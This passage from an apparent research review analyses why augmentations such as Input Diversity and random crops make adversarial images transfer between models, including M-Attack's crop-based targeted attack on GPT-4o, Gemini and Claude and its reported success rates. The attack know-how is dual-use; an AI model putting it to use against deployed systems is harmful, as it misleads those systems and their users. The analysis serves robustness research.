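| Inception v3 | 3.1 | 0.43 | 8.7 | 1.23 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4.7 | 0.23 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10.1 | 0.52 | 10.3 | 0.90 |
| Robust ResNet-50, trained at 8/255 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
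| Robust ResNet-50, main comparison | 37.3 | 1.4 | 28 | 0.92 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | 815 | 11 | 228 | 0.71 |
| Robust ViT-B | 6,502 | 135 | 2,690 | 0.59 |

With 20 draws, DI lowers the variance on all six standard surrogates and raises it on eight of the nine robust ones. The bias is similar in both groups, averaging 0.98 for standard surrogates and 0.85 for robust ones. This difference in variance despite similar bias is the most direct evidence for the variance explanation.

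The comparison favours DI, however, because it averages 20 gradients for DI but uses only one for the plain attack. The DI attack in these experiments draws one transformation per step, so over ten steps it collects ten gradients, the same number as a plain attack. When the number of gradients is equal, DI raises the variance on five of the six standard surrogates, yet it improves transfer from all six. Jiang and Chen caution that their measurement describes the two groups' gradients and does not break down the causes of the attack's success.

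Another experiment confirms that augmentation adds noise. DI did the most damage on the robust surrogate when combined with spectrum simulation, lowering success on Swin-B from 41.8% to 26.2%. Jiang and Chen suspected that spectrum simulation had already removed the gradient's noise, leaving none for DI to remove. Before testing this, they recorded a prediction that spectrum simulation would make the gradient more consistent, so that two independent estimates of it would agree more closely. But consistency fell in all 24 cases they measured, which covered eight augmentation settings on three surrogates. On the robust ResNet-50, it was 0.97 without augmentation, 0.58 with Admix, 0.28 with block shuffling, and between 0.42 and 0.13 with spectrum simulation, depending on its strength. A single augmented gradient is thus generally noisier than a plain one, and only averaging over draws can bring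 the variance below its original level.

The variance explanation could still hold if the plain attack's errors persist from step to step, while an augmented attack's errors change with each draw and cancel. But Jiang and Chen measured noise with pixel changes of at most 1/255, and their attack moves each pixel by 2/255 per step, so most of that noise should already change from step to step without augmentation. DI is more likely to average away something that persists under small pixel changes but not under a resize or a shift, which they measured as signal.

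The sizes of the effects also fit the explanation poorly. DI helped most on Swin-B, the noisiest standard surrogate, adding 23.3 percentage points. But it added 13.2 points on ViT-B/16, whose signal-to-noise ratio is about 50 times higher, and only 9.8 on Inception v3, whose ratio lies between the two. When robust surrogates attacked Swin-B, DI lowered the main ResNet-50's result by 12.3 points and the robust ViT-B's by only 6.1, although it raised the variance far more on the ViT-B. The robust ViT-B had the smaller bias, so the harm seems to follow the bias more closely than the added variance.

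### Deriving the threshold

Jiang and Chen also showed mathematically how one transformation can help a noisy surrogate and harm a clean one. They write the plain gradient as $\mu + \eta$, where $\mu$ is the signal and $\eta$ is random noise with a mean of zero, and they assume that the best direction for attacking the target model is $\mu$ itself. They measure alignment as the average length of the gradient along $\mu$ divided by the gradient's root-mean-square length. For the plain gradient, the squared alignment is

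$$A_{\text{plain}}^2 = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\eta\|^2} = \frac{\rho}{\rho+1}.$$

Augmentation turns the signal into a new vector with cosine $c$ to the old one. It also changes the amount of noise relative to the signal, from $1/\rho$ to $b/\rho$. The factor $b$ takes in both the effect of the transformation on the noise and the averaging over $m$ draws, and it is proportional to $1/m$. The squared alignment becomes

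$$A_{\text{aug}}^2 = \frac{c^2}{1 + b/\rho} = \frac{c^2\rho}{\rho+b}.$$

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the factor by which augmentation changes the squared alignment:

$$\frac{A_{\text{aug}}^2}{A_{\text{plain}}^2} = \frac{c^2(\rho+1)}{\rho+b}.$$

If $b < c^2 < 1$, this factor falls steadily as $\rho$ rises, from $c^2/b$ for a gradient that is nearly all noise to $c^2$ for one with no noise. It equals 1 at exactly one point, found by setting $c^2(\rho+1) = \rho + b$:

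$$\rho^* = \frac{c^2-b}{1-c^2}.$$

Below $\rho^*$ augmentation improves alignment, and above it augmentation makes alignment worse.

Suppose a transformation keeps most of the direction ($c = 0.9$) and averaging leaves a tenth of the relative noise ($b = 0.1$). At $\rho = 1$, the ratio for the standard ResNet-50, the squared alignment changes by a factor of $0.81 \times 2/1.1 \approx 1.47$, so the alignment rises by about 21%. At $\rho = 37$, the ratio for the robust ResNet-50, the factor is $0.81 \times 38/37.1 \approx 0.83$, so the alignment falls by about 9%. The change switches from a gain to a loss at $\rho^* = 0.71/0.19 \approx 3.7$.

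This result depends on averaging. If $b = 0.1$ came from ten draws, a single draw would have $b = 1$. The squared alignment would then change by a factor of 0.81 whatever the value of $\rho$, so alignment would fall by 10% for noisy and clean surrogates alike. With two draws, $b$ is 0.5 and the crossover is at about 1.6, so augmentation already helps the standard surrogate in the example.

Part of the theorem is nearly true by definition. If a gradient has no noise and already points in the best direction, any change of direction must make it worse. The substantive claim is that there is a single crossover, but its location depends entirely on $c$ and $b$.

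### Where the model fails

The derivation treats augmentation as a fixed linear operation on the plain gradient. Jiang and Chen tested this on the 13 surrogates for which they could estimate such an operation. The prediction error was 1.04 to 1.28 times as long as the plain gradient. The averaged DI gradient on these surrogates was generally no longer than the plain one, so predicting a zero gradient would usually have been more accurate.

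Jiang and Chen also used measured constants to compute a threshold for each surrogate, fixed the rule in advance, and tested it on seven surrogates they had not yet used in attacks. The rule predicted that DI would do harm on all seven. It was right about the two robust surrogates but wrong about the five standard ones, which gained between 9.8 and 23.3 percentage points. The test wasn't entirely fair, because the constants came from averages of 20 draws and the attack uses one per step. But they report that with one draw, only one of the seven surrogates would have a crossover at all.

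A simpler rule did better. It switches DI off if the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at slightly noisy copies of it exceeds 0.92. This rule predicted the direction of the effect for all seven surrogates, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Its success is weaker evidence for the variance explanation than it looks, because the rule mostly detects whether a surrogate is robust. Across 27 cases on three datasets, the rule was right 21 times, as often as one that only checks how the surrogate was trained.

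Both the theory and the simpler rule wrongly predict that DI should help the robust ResNet-50 trained at 8/255. Its noise, variance ratio and bias all resemble those of a standard surrogate, but DI lowers its success on both target models. Jiang and Chen suspect that a ResNet-50 is too small for such strong adversarial training, which cut its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 54.5%. That might explain why its gradient is noisy, but not why removing the noise fails to help.

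The effect also nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. At the usual amount of resizing, DI changed transfer by between −0.1 and +1.5 percentage points on all seven surrogates, and the simpler rule was right about only three of them. The trade-off predicts that DI would harm the six robust surrogates, which had almost no gradient noise, yet four of them gained slightly. The small images may be one reason, and another is that all the target models were robust. On CIFAR-10, DI lowered transfer from one robust surrogate by 6.8 points against a standard target model but did not lower it against a robust one. DI also added less than one point when Jiang and Chen made images on a CLIP encoder and tested them on robust CIFAR-10 models. The surrogate's gradient noise is the same whatever the target model, so it cannot explain such differences by itself.

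The assumption about the target model may be the most serious weakness. Across the 15 surrogates, the measured values of $c$ run from 0.18 to 0.82, all below the 0.9 in the worked example. Jiang and Chen also derived a version of the formula for random transformations, in which the denominator becomes $a\rho + b$ and $a$ is slightly above 1. With their measured constants, it predicts that DI roughly halves the alignment on both the standard and the robust ResNet-50. But transfer rose by 14.6 points from one and fell by 10.3 points from the other.

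The formula gives this result because it takes the surrogate's own signal as the ideal direction, so turning away from it can only hurt. Jiang and Chen give a more general version for a target model whose best direction is some other vector $u$. The factor $c^2$ then becomes

$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{\cos(\mu', u)}{\cos(\mu, u)}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu'$ is the signal after augmentation and both cosines are positive. If augmentation turns the signal away from $u$, $\Gamma$ is below 1 and the threshold works as before. If augmentation turns the signal towards $u$, $\Gamma$ is above 1, and augmentation can improve transfer even from a surrogate whose gradient has no noise at all.

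## The shared-features explanation

The shared-features explanation suggests why augmentation might turn the surrogate's gradient towards the direction that works best against the target model. Models trained on similar data learn some of the same features, so a perturbation that disrupts those features should fool many models. Random resizing or shifting supposedly destroys patterns that only the surrogate uses, so averaging the gradient over transformed copies of the input removes those patterns and leaves the shared features.

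### Predictive but fragile features

The shared-features explanation comes partly from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers learn any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see and that a tiny perturbation can reverse. To test this, they altered training images slightly so that one network misclassified them, relabelled each image with the wrong category, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, nearly every label looked wrong. The new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the labels of ordinary images. The first network's adversarial images also tended to transfer best to the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images.

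A feature is "fragile" here if a carefully chosen perturbation can reverse it. A random resize is not chosen to do that, so it may leave the feature intact. The explanation works only if shared features survive random resizing and most private features do not. Ilyas and colleagues did not test this.

If two models use the same features, their gradients should point in similar directions, so researchers usually test for shared features with the gradient alignment measure of Demontis and colleagues. But alignment measures only the combined effect of all the features at one image, and doesn't show which of them the models share.

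### A bound from smoothness and similarity

Yang and colleagues later proved a lower bound on transfer that depends on gradient alignment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, restated it with a more local measure of smoothness. They count a transfer as successful if both models classify the clean image correctly and the perturbed one wrongly. For a strong attack, the bound has the form

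$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1-S},$$

where $S$ is the lowest gradient alignment between the two models on any clean image. $C$ is larger when the surrogate is accurate, easy for the attack to fool, and smooth. A smooth surrogate is one whose loss has little curvature, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian over the pixels. Smoothness matters because the attack moves away from the clean image, and a gradient that changes slowly remains useful for longer.

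The bound gives the direction of each effect, but it is too loose to predict success. If the attack nearly always fools the surrogate and the target model's curvature matters little, $k$ is about 1.41. Even with $C = 1$, the bound is positive only if $S$ exceeds 0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.141 between two ordinary networks, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, and the lowest alignment on any image must be lower still.

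They used the bound to explain why surrogates trained on very weak adversarial examples transfer better than standard ones, and why strong adversarial training removes the advantage. As the training perturbations grew, the surrogates' smoothness rose quickly and then levelled off, while their alignment with standard target models kept falling. Weak adversarial training therefore makes surrogates much smoother with only a small loss of alignment.

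Across many differently trained surrogates, Zhang and colleagues found that alignment correlated with transfer at 0.59 to 0.92 and smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, target model and perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for alignment weakened and that for smoothness strengthened as the limit grew. With DenseNet-121 as the target model, for example, raising the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation for alignment from 0.88 to 0.59 and raised that for smoothness from 0.42 to 0.70. Alignment at the clean image evidently predicts transfer less well when the attack can move further from that image.

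### Augmentation in training and in the attack

Zhang and colleagues also tested augmenting the surrogate's training data. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Cutout blanks out a random region. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and moves some of the label's probability to other categories. The table compares these with two training methods meant to make the surrogate smoother. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 and the target model a standard VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack uses no momentum or input augmentation. Where the table lists two success rates, they are for the weakest and strongest settings.

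| Surrogate's training | Gradient alignment | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 71.9%, 53.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8%, 46.8% |
| Cutmix | 0.036 | 37.6%, 15.7% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 49.1%, 27.6% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.196 | 94.1% |

All four augmentations reduced alignment. Cutout reduced it the least, and its effect was close to zero on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The other three change the labels, which Zhang and colleagues suspect does more harm than changing the image. They attribute the overall reduction to a shift in the data, because a surrogate trained on altered data learns somewhat different features from a target model trained on the originals.

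When the VGG-16 was also trained with mixup, its alignment with the mixup surrogate was 0.160, higher than the alignment between two standard networks. The features two models share therefore depend heavily on how each was trained.

These results concern augmentation while training the surrogate, so they don't show that augmenting inputs during the attack harms transfer. Mixup in training changes the surrogate's weights, and so which features it has, while input augmentation leaves the weights alone and changes which existing features the attack uses. The two can have opposite effects even when the operation is similar. Mixup in training lowered transfer, but Admix, which blends a faint second image into the input during the attack, raises it.

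Penalizing the input gradient raised transfer success by about 22 percentage points but left alignment almost unchanged. Large gains in transfer therefore don't require better alignment at the clean image, so better transfer under augmentation is not by itself evidence that the attack has found more shared features.

### Alignment with and without Input Diversity

Jiang and Chen tested more directly whether DI turns the surrogate's gradient towards the target model's. Because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, they compared signs. Their measure, sign alignment, is the share of entries on which the two models agree minus the share on which they disagree. They averaged 20 draws of the DI gradient on up to 500 ImageNet images that both models classified correctly. They paired each of four surrogates, one standard and three robust, with three target models, for twelve pairs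 in total.

DI raised sign alignment on all three standard pairs, by 0.004 to 0.009. Each increase was at least eight times its standard error, so the effect is real but small. The average increase of 0.0053 means about 400 more of an image's 150,528 gradient entries agree in sign. On the robust surrogates, DI lowered alignment on eight of the nine pairs, but the average decrease across all nine was only 0.0004, and only two of the changes were clearly different from zero. Jiang and Chen decline to attribute a loss of ten or more percentage points in attack success to such a small change.

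The changes are in the directions the shared-features explanation would predict if resizing removes private patterns from standard surrogates and damages shared ones in robust surrogates. However, like the paper's variance measurements, the test compares an average of 20 augmented gradients with a single plain one, so the noise reduction from averaging could by itself explain the rise on the standard surrogate. A better baseline would average the plain gradient over 20 slightly noisy copies of the image.

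The length of the averaged gradient is another reason to doubt this explanation. When DI could shrink the image to as little as 60% of its width, the standard surrogate's averaged gradient was typically 0.24 times as long as its plain gradient. If averaging had cancelled only private patterns, alignment should have risen roughly fourfold. It rose by 0.0056, which would be a fourfold rise only if it had started near 0.002. Either the models had almost nothing in common to begin with, or averaging also removed much of the shared signal.

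Jiang and Chen also checked whether the change in alignment predicts which images DI affects. They attacked Swin-B from a robust ResNet-50, and DI turned 18.5% of the images from successes into failures. Measured at the clean image, alignment changed by an average of −0.0001 for those images and +0.0001 for the unaffected ones, a difference well within chance. Images with the largest falls in alignment were no more likely to fail than the rest.

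Measurements along the attack's path did better. Jiang and Chen recorded alignment at each of the ten steps for eight pairs of models. Whenever DI changed a pair's average alignment, it changed the success rate in the same direction. For individual images, the typical correlation between alignment along the path and whether DI changed the outcome was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The target model's margin, meaning how strongly it still favours the correct label, correlated more strongly, at 0.34, but margin is nearly a measure of the outcome itself, so it provides little evidence about the cause.

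The path results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that alignment at the clean image is only part of what matters. They do not show the direction of causation, because the attacks with and without DI visit different images, where the target model's gradient also differs. Jiang and Chen say their experiments do not establish a shared-feature mechanism.

### What surviving a transformation implies

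The explanation also depends on an inference from one model to others. If a pattern still raises the surrogate's loss after the image is resized, the surrogate responds to it stably, but other models may not respond to it. A network could learn a pattern that no other model uses and recognise it at many sizes and positions, and resizing would then not remove it from the gradient. Conversely, two models might both be sensitive to fine detail that resizing blurs away.

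Surviving a transformation is evidence of sharing only if shared patterns survive more often than private ones. Suppose a fifth of the patterns in a surrogate's gradient are shared. If 80% of the shared patterns and 40% of the private ones survive a resize, a third of the remaining patterns are shared, which makes the gradient more useful. If both kinds survive equally often, the proportion stays at a fifth.

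*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* describes transformed copies as an implicit ensemble but accepts part of this objection, conceding that they are not independently trained models. It argues that averaging favours patterns that work across architectures when the copies supply varied directions that are "not purely source-specific", but that condition is what needs to be shown.

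Robust surrogates illustrate the gap between stability and sharing. In the networks that Jiang and Chen used to vary the strength of adversarial training, gradient consistency under small pixel noise was 0.99 for the one trained at 0.5/255 and 0.98 for the one trained at 4/255. Yet without DI, the first fooled Swin-B far more often than the second. Both gradients were almost perfectly stable, but they were not equally useful against another model. (Stability under pixel noise is not the same as stability under resizing, so this is an analogy and not a direct test.)

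### Measuring what models share

Better evidence comes from studies that compare models with each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' vectors must overlap. Changing one feature then changes others, which an attack can exploit. If a second model's feature vectors are a rotated copy of the first's, the inner products between features are the same in both models, so the best attack direction in the input is also the same.

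The experiment varied how similar the arrangements were across models trained from different random seeds. When all the features in the data were correlated, the arrangements were similar and attacks transferred 98% of the time. The rate fell to 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated. Structure in the data can therefore lead separately trained models to share weaknesses. This supports the first half of the shared-features explanation, but it does not show that random transformations select those weaknesses.

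*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) separates two sources of similarity between detectors of faked images that usually occur together, shared network design and shared training data. Shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer, which suggests that fine-tuning does not erase the sensitivities a model inherits. The association was especially strong for an attack that uses expectation over transformation, the averaging method of Athalye and colleagues. This would be expected if averaging favours inherited features, but the attack also differed from the comparison attack in other ways.

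The evidence on robust models is less consistent. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which input regions classifiers are sensitive to. Similarity was near zero between standard classifiers, and between standard and robust ones, but positive among robust classifiers, even when their architectures differed. Transfer followed the same pattern, and among robust classifiers a plain attack did about as well as the strongest transfer method tested. Augmentation may therefore add little when models are already similar.

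But *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that robust surrogates transfer well to many kinds of model, as Jiang and Chen's robust ResNet-50 did. These results are hard to reconcile with near-zero similarity between robust and standard classifiers, unless the similarity measure misses something or the findings differ because the models and attacks did. *Defense That Attacks* attributes the broad transfer to features that capture whole objects instead of local texture. Its evidence includes attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a model's answer. These maps are weaker evidence of shared features than a comparison of gradients, because two models can rely on the same part of an image but respond to different patterns within it.

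If robust surrogates do rely on widely shared features, damaging those features should hurt transfer to many architectures. Jiang and Chen found something close to this. With one robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI reduced transfer to a standard ResNet-50 by 11.6 percentage points, nearly as much as it reduced transfer to Swin-B. They offer the interpretation that resizing distorts directions that many architectures share.

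### Interactions between pixels

Another line of work breaks the perturbation into parts and asks how far they depend on one another. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, borrowed the method from game theory, treating parts of the perturbation as players who cooperate to fool the surrogate. Let $v(A)$ be the attack's effect when only the parts in set $A$ are present. The interaction between parts $i$ and $j$ is

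$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_A\big[v(A\cup\{i,j\}) - v(A\cup\{i\}) - v(A\cup\{j\}) + v(A)\big],$$

averaged over sets $A$ of the other parts. If two parts each raise the loss by 1 on their own and by 5 together, their interaction is 3.

Wang and colleagues proposed that large interactions indicate overfitting to the surrogate. On four ImageNet networks, perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well. They divided the image into a 16 by 16 grid and penalised interactions between its cells during the attack. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, the penalty raised the attack's success rate on Inception v3 from 29.4% to 56.4%. Averaging gradients over Gaussian noise, without the penalty, reached 56.8% on the same pair.

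Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the theory in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. Under simplifying assumptions, they argue that twelve methods all reduce interactions. These methods include averaging over Gaussian noise and randomly masking the image. DI and the translation method appear in their survey of earlier attacks but are not among the twelve, so the theory does not yet cover resizing or shifting.

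Nor does it measure sharing. To second order, the sum of all the interactions, including each part's interaction with itself, is

$$\sum_{i,j} I_{ij} \approx \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the surrogate's loss at the clean image. This is the surrogate's curvature along the perturbation, and no other model enters the calculation. A perturbation with large interactions gets more of its effect from that curvature, and this part of the effect transfers only if the target model's loss curves in a similar way. The interaction account is therefore closer to the smoothness half of the earlier bound than to the similarity half. Zhang, Wang and colleagues in fact assume that different models encode some similar concepts, because otherwise they would have no basis for discussing transfer.

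One of the account's original motivations has also weakened. Wang and colleagues showed that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than single-step attacks, and cited evidence that multi-step attacks transfer less well. In later experiments with a fixed step size, attacks with more steps transferred better. The correlation that Wang and colleagues measured doesn't depend on this comparison, but *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) complicates it. For a ResNet-18, adversarial images transferred better when their pixels had stronger high-order interactions, which involve many other pixels. That study measured interactions in the whole image rather than in the perturbation, so both results can be true, but fewer interactions don't always mean better transfer.

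Zhang, Wang and colleagues also suggest why interactions might matter. Classifiers usually agree on the correct label but often differ on the second most likely one. An attack that pushes a picture of a cat towards "dog" may fail on a model whose second choice is "horse", whereas one that mainly weakens "cat" should work on both models. The researchers argue that perturbations with small interactions tend to work by weakening the correct label. In this version of the explanation, the models share the correct label as their top choice. A contrastive encoder does not rank labels, so the argument does not apply to it directly.

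## Random crops on contrastive encoders

Researchers developed the four explanations on classifiers, mostly with augmentations that keep nearly the whole picture. Some of the most successful recent attacks on vision-language models use a harsher augmentation, the random crop, which keeps one rectangle of the image and enlarges it to full size. Most of the evidence about why this works comes from two papers by one research group. There is much less evidence on DI, which is gentler.

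### Input Diversity on CLIP

Jiang and Chen ran one small test of DI on a CLIP encoder. They first measured the encoder's gradient consistency under small pixel noise. CLIP scored 0.72, within the range of eight standard classifiers (0.36 to 0.90) and well below three robust ones (0.98 or higher). The share of fine detail in its gradient was also typical of a standard classifier. If gradient noise determines whether DI helps, DI should help on CLIP.

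They then made adversarial images on CLIP and tested them on three robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Applying DI at every step raised the success rates from 13.9% to 14.5%, from 16.1% to 16.6% and from 8.4% to 9.0%.

These gains are in the predicted direction, but they are very weak evidence. Half a percentage point is five of the 1,000 images, and Jiang and Chen give no confidence intervals for this test. The rates also count any images that the target model gets wrong without an attack, so the attack may account for only part of each rate.

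The choice of target models is a bigger problem, because robust targets hide DI's effect for other surrogates too. On ImageNet, DI added 13.0 percentage points to a standard ResNet-50's success against Swin-B, but only 1.1 and 1.3 points against two robust ResNet-50s. A half-point gain against robust targets could therefore accompany either a large gain or no gain against standard ones. The targets were also classifiers of tiny images, so the test doesn't cover transfer between encoders. Jiang and Chen leave multimodal systems to future work.

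### Source crops and reference crops

Crops have had much more attention. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced a targeted attack called M-Attack, which pushes an image towards a reference image showing what the attacker wants the target model to see. At each step, the attack draws a random source crop $S$ of the perturbed image and a random reference crop $R$ of the reference image, then increases the cosine similarity between their embeddings. With $\hat f$ for an embedding scaled to length one, the attack looks for the perturbation that solves

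$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{S,R}\big[\hat f(S(x+\delta))^\top \hat f(R(x_{\text{ref}}))\big].$$

Random crops use the same expected-loss formula, but heavy crops don't count as extra surrogates in Lin and colleagues' sense because they violate the loss-preserving condition. The top half of a street scene may contain only sky, and its embedding may be far from the whole scene's. Training on random crops makes CLIP tolerant of mild crops, but the model cannot recover a subject that a crop has removed.

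Li and colleagues want any two crops to overlap, which keeps the content consistent, and each crop to add something new. Their formula for the second requirement says that two crops together cover at least as much as either one alone. This is true of any two crops, so they presumably meant "more than". When no crop covered more than 40% of the image, success on GPT-4o was 57%, compared with 95% when every crop covered at least half. Small crops often miss the subject and often fail to overlap, so either requirement could explain the drop.

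Source and reference crops affect the gradient differently. A source crop determines which part of the image the encoder processes, and so which pixels the attack changes. Pixels outside the crop don't affect the similarity, so their gradient is zero at that step. A reference crop changes the embedding that the attack aims at, but not the view of the perturbed image.

Li and colleagues found that the perturbation builds up towards the centre of the image, and they interpret this as a focus on regions rich in meaning. But the source crops would cause this build-up even if the centre contained nothing of interest. A square crop with half the image's area is 71% as wide as the image, so it always contains the central 41% of the width and height. Pixels there get an update at every step, whereas a corner pixel gets one only when the crop reaches the corner.

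Reference crops are simpler to analyse, because cosine similarity is linear in the scaled reference embedding. If the attack draws the two crops independently, then for any given source crop,

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\hat f(S(z))^\top \hat r_R\big] = \hat f(S(z))^\top\, \mathbb{E}_R[\hat r_R],$$

where $z = x+\delta$ and $\hat r_R$ is the embedding of the reference crop. On average, cropping the reference at random is the same as aiming at one fixed vector, the mean embedding of its crops. If that mean points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the whole reference image, reference crops change little except to add noise. No such shortcut exists for source crops, because the encoder is not linear in the pixels.

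### M-Attack with and without crops

AttackVLM, the 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues, uses the older approach of matching whole images. Li and colleagues compared it with the crop-based M-Attack on 100 images. Against GPT-4o, AttackVLM succeeded on 2% of the images and M-Attack on 95%. AttackVLM succeeded on at most 1% against either Gemini 2.0 or Claude 3.5, while M-Attack succeeded on 78% and 29% respectively. M-Attack's perturbations were slightly smaller on average, so its advantage does not come from changing the image more.

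These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. The target model describes both the adversarial image and the reference image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the rating exceeds 0.3, although the rating instructions describe scores between 0.3 and 0.5 as sharing only a general theme. On a set of 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% at this threshold and 61.4% at 0.4. Only 13% of the original 100 descriptions matched every keyword that people had assigned to the reference image.

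AttackVLM also used a single CLIP encoder as its surrogate, whereas M-Attack averaged over three, so Li and colleagues ran their own attack with and without each kind of crop. Without source crops, it failed on most images, whether or not they cropped the reference. With source crops, it worked well, and cropping the reference made little difference. The main text reports a slight advantage on Claude 3.5 for cropping the reference, but the appendix reports the opposite, which suggests the difference is within the noise. The linearity argument predicts that cropping the reference will matter little if the mean embedding of the crops is close to that of the whole reference.

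Using one encoder instead of three cut M-Attack's success rate by about 40%. Even then, it would succeed far more often than AttackVLM, so the source crops must account for much of the difference.

Li and colleagues also compared how well each version fitted the surrogates. Matching whole images produced the highest similarity between the finished image and the reference, but the worst transfer. They conclude that source crops prevent overfitting. Part of the similarity gap is built into the comparison, because only whole-image matching directly maximises the similarity they measured. As with classifiers, calling the gap overfitting doesn't explain what the whole-image attack fits in the surrogates that other models lack.

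Li and colleagues' theoretical argument does not fill this gap. It uses optimal transport, which finds the pairing between two sets of items with the least overall mismatch. Under certain conditions, pairing crops with crops gives no more mismatch than pairing the two whole images, and they infer that crop matching produces stronger attacks. But this mismatch is measured on the surrogate, and in their own experiment the closest match between whole images on the surrogate went with the worst transfer. A lower mismatch there is therefore a poor reason to expect success on other models.

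Rotating or shifting the source image also worked reasonably well, but randomly changing its colours did not, so randomness alone is evidently not enough. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to rotations and shifts pushing part of the picture out of view, as crops do. But all three also move the picture relative to the encoder's patch grid, which colour changes do not. Testing DI would help separate these two effects, because it moves the picture on the grid but keeps all of it in view.

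### Nearly orthogonal gradients

The patch grid is central to the group's second paper, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much M-Attack's gradient changes from one crop to the next. They held the reference crop fixed, drew pairs of source crops and compared the gradients on the pixels the pair shared. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the two crops cover. When overlap was below 0.8, the cosine similarity of the gradients was below 0.1. Two crops of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their pixels, so even crops that look almost the same can give nearly orthogonal gradients. When both the source and the reference crop changed at every step, as they do in M-Attack, the similarity between successive gradients was close to zero.

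Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way a vision transformer divides the image. If $p_i$ holds the pixels of patch $i$, the network first computes

$$t_i = E\,p_i + q_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial p_i} = E^\top \frac{\partial c}{\partial t_i},$$

where $E$ is the learned projection, $q_i$ marks the patch's position and $c$ is the cosine similarity. The gradient on every patch is therefore a mixture of the same learned patterns, the rows of $E$, laid out on a fixed grid. If the crop shifts by half a patch, the grid falls on different parts of the picture. A given pixel then gets its gradient from a different place in the pattern, even if the later layers respond in much the same way. In practice they also respond differently, because the content of every patch has changed. The gradients are also spiky, with a few very large values, so a misalignment of a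 few pixels can destroy most of the similarity.

A convolutional network has less of this problem. In a visual comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a ResNet-50's gradient pattern stayed consistent across heavily overlapping crops, while a vision transformer's changed dramatically.

Under small pixel noise, the order is reversed. Jiang and Chen measured a consistency of 0.90 for a standard ViT-B/16 and 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50. A vision transformer's gradient can thus be stable when every pixel changes slightly but unstable when the picture moves. A small-noise test measures only the first kind of stability, so CLIP's score of 0.72 is weak evidence of how its gradient will behave under crops.

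The patch-grid explanation is plausible, but these measurements do not isolate it, because random crops vary the object's scale as well as its position. A cleaner test would compare shifting the image by exactly one patch with shifting it by half a patch. The full shift moves the content further but keeps each patch intact, so it should disturb the gradient less if the grid is the main cause. If the explanation is right, averaging several crops should also help less on CLIP's convolutional encoders, where gradients from different crops should already agree fairly well.

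### What averaging over crops removes

M-Attack-V2, the attack that Zhao and colleagues built on these findings, averages the gradients of $K$ source crops at each step, usually ten. Write the gradient from crop $k$ as $g_k = \mu + \xi_k$. Here $\mu$ is the mean over all crops, and $\xi_k$ is what is peculiar to this one, with a mean of zero and an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K g_k-\mu\Big\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k\neq l}\mathbb{E}[\xi_k^\top \xi_l].$$

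If the attack draws the crops independently and the reference is fixed, each term in the last sum equals $\mathbb{E}[\xi_k]^\top\mathbb{E}[\xi_l]$, which is zero, so only the usual $\sigma^2/K$ remains.

The theorem in the paper instead gives an upper bound with an extra term,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average cosine similarity between the peculiar parts of two crop gradients. Zhao and colleagues interpret the extra term as the part that survives averaging because crops share a common direction. But that common direction is $\mu$, which they have already subtracted. Overlap between crops can make $\mu$ longer, but it does not correlate the remainders of independent draws. With independent crops and a fixed reference, the extra term can only make the bound looser.

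A correlation does arise if the reference is random and all the source crops in a step share it, as they do in the objective of M-Attack-V2. An unusual reference then pulls all $K$ gradients the same way. Splitting the variance into a part $\sigma_S^2$ from the source crops and a part $\sigma_R^2$ from the reference gives

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{K} + \sigma_R^2 .$$

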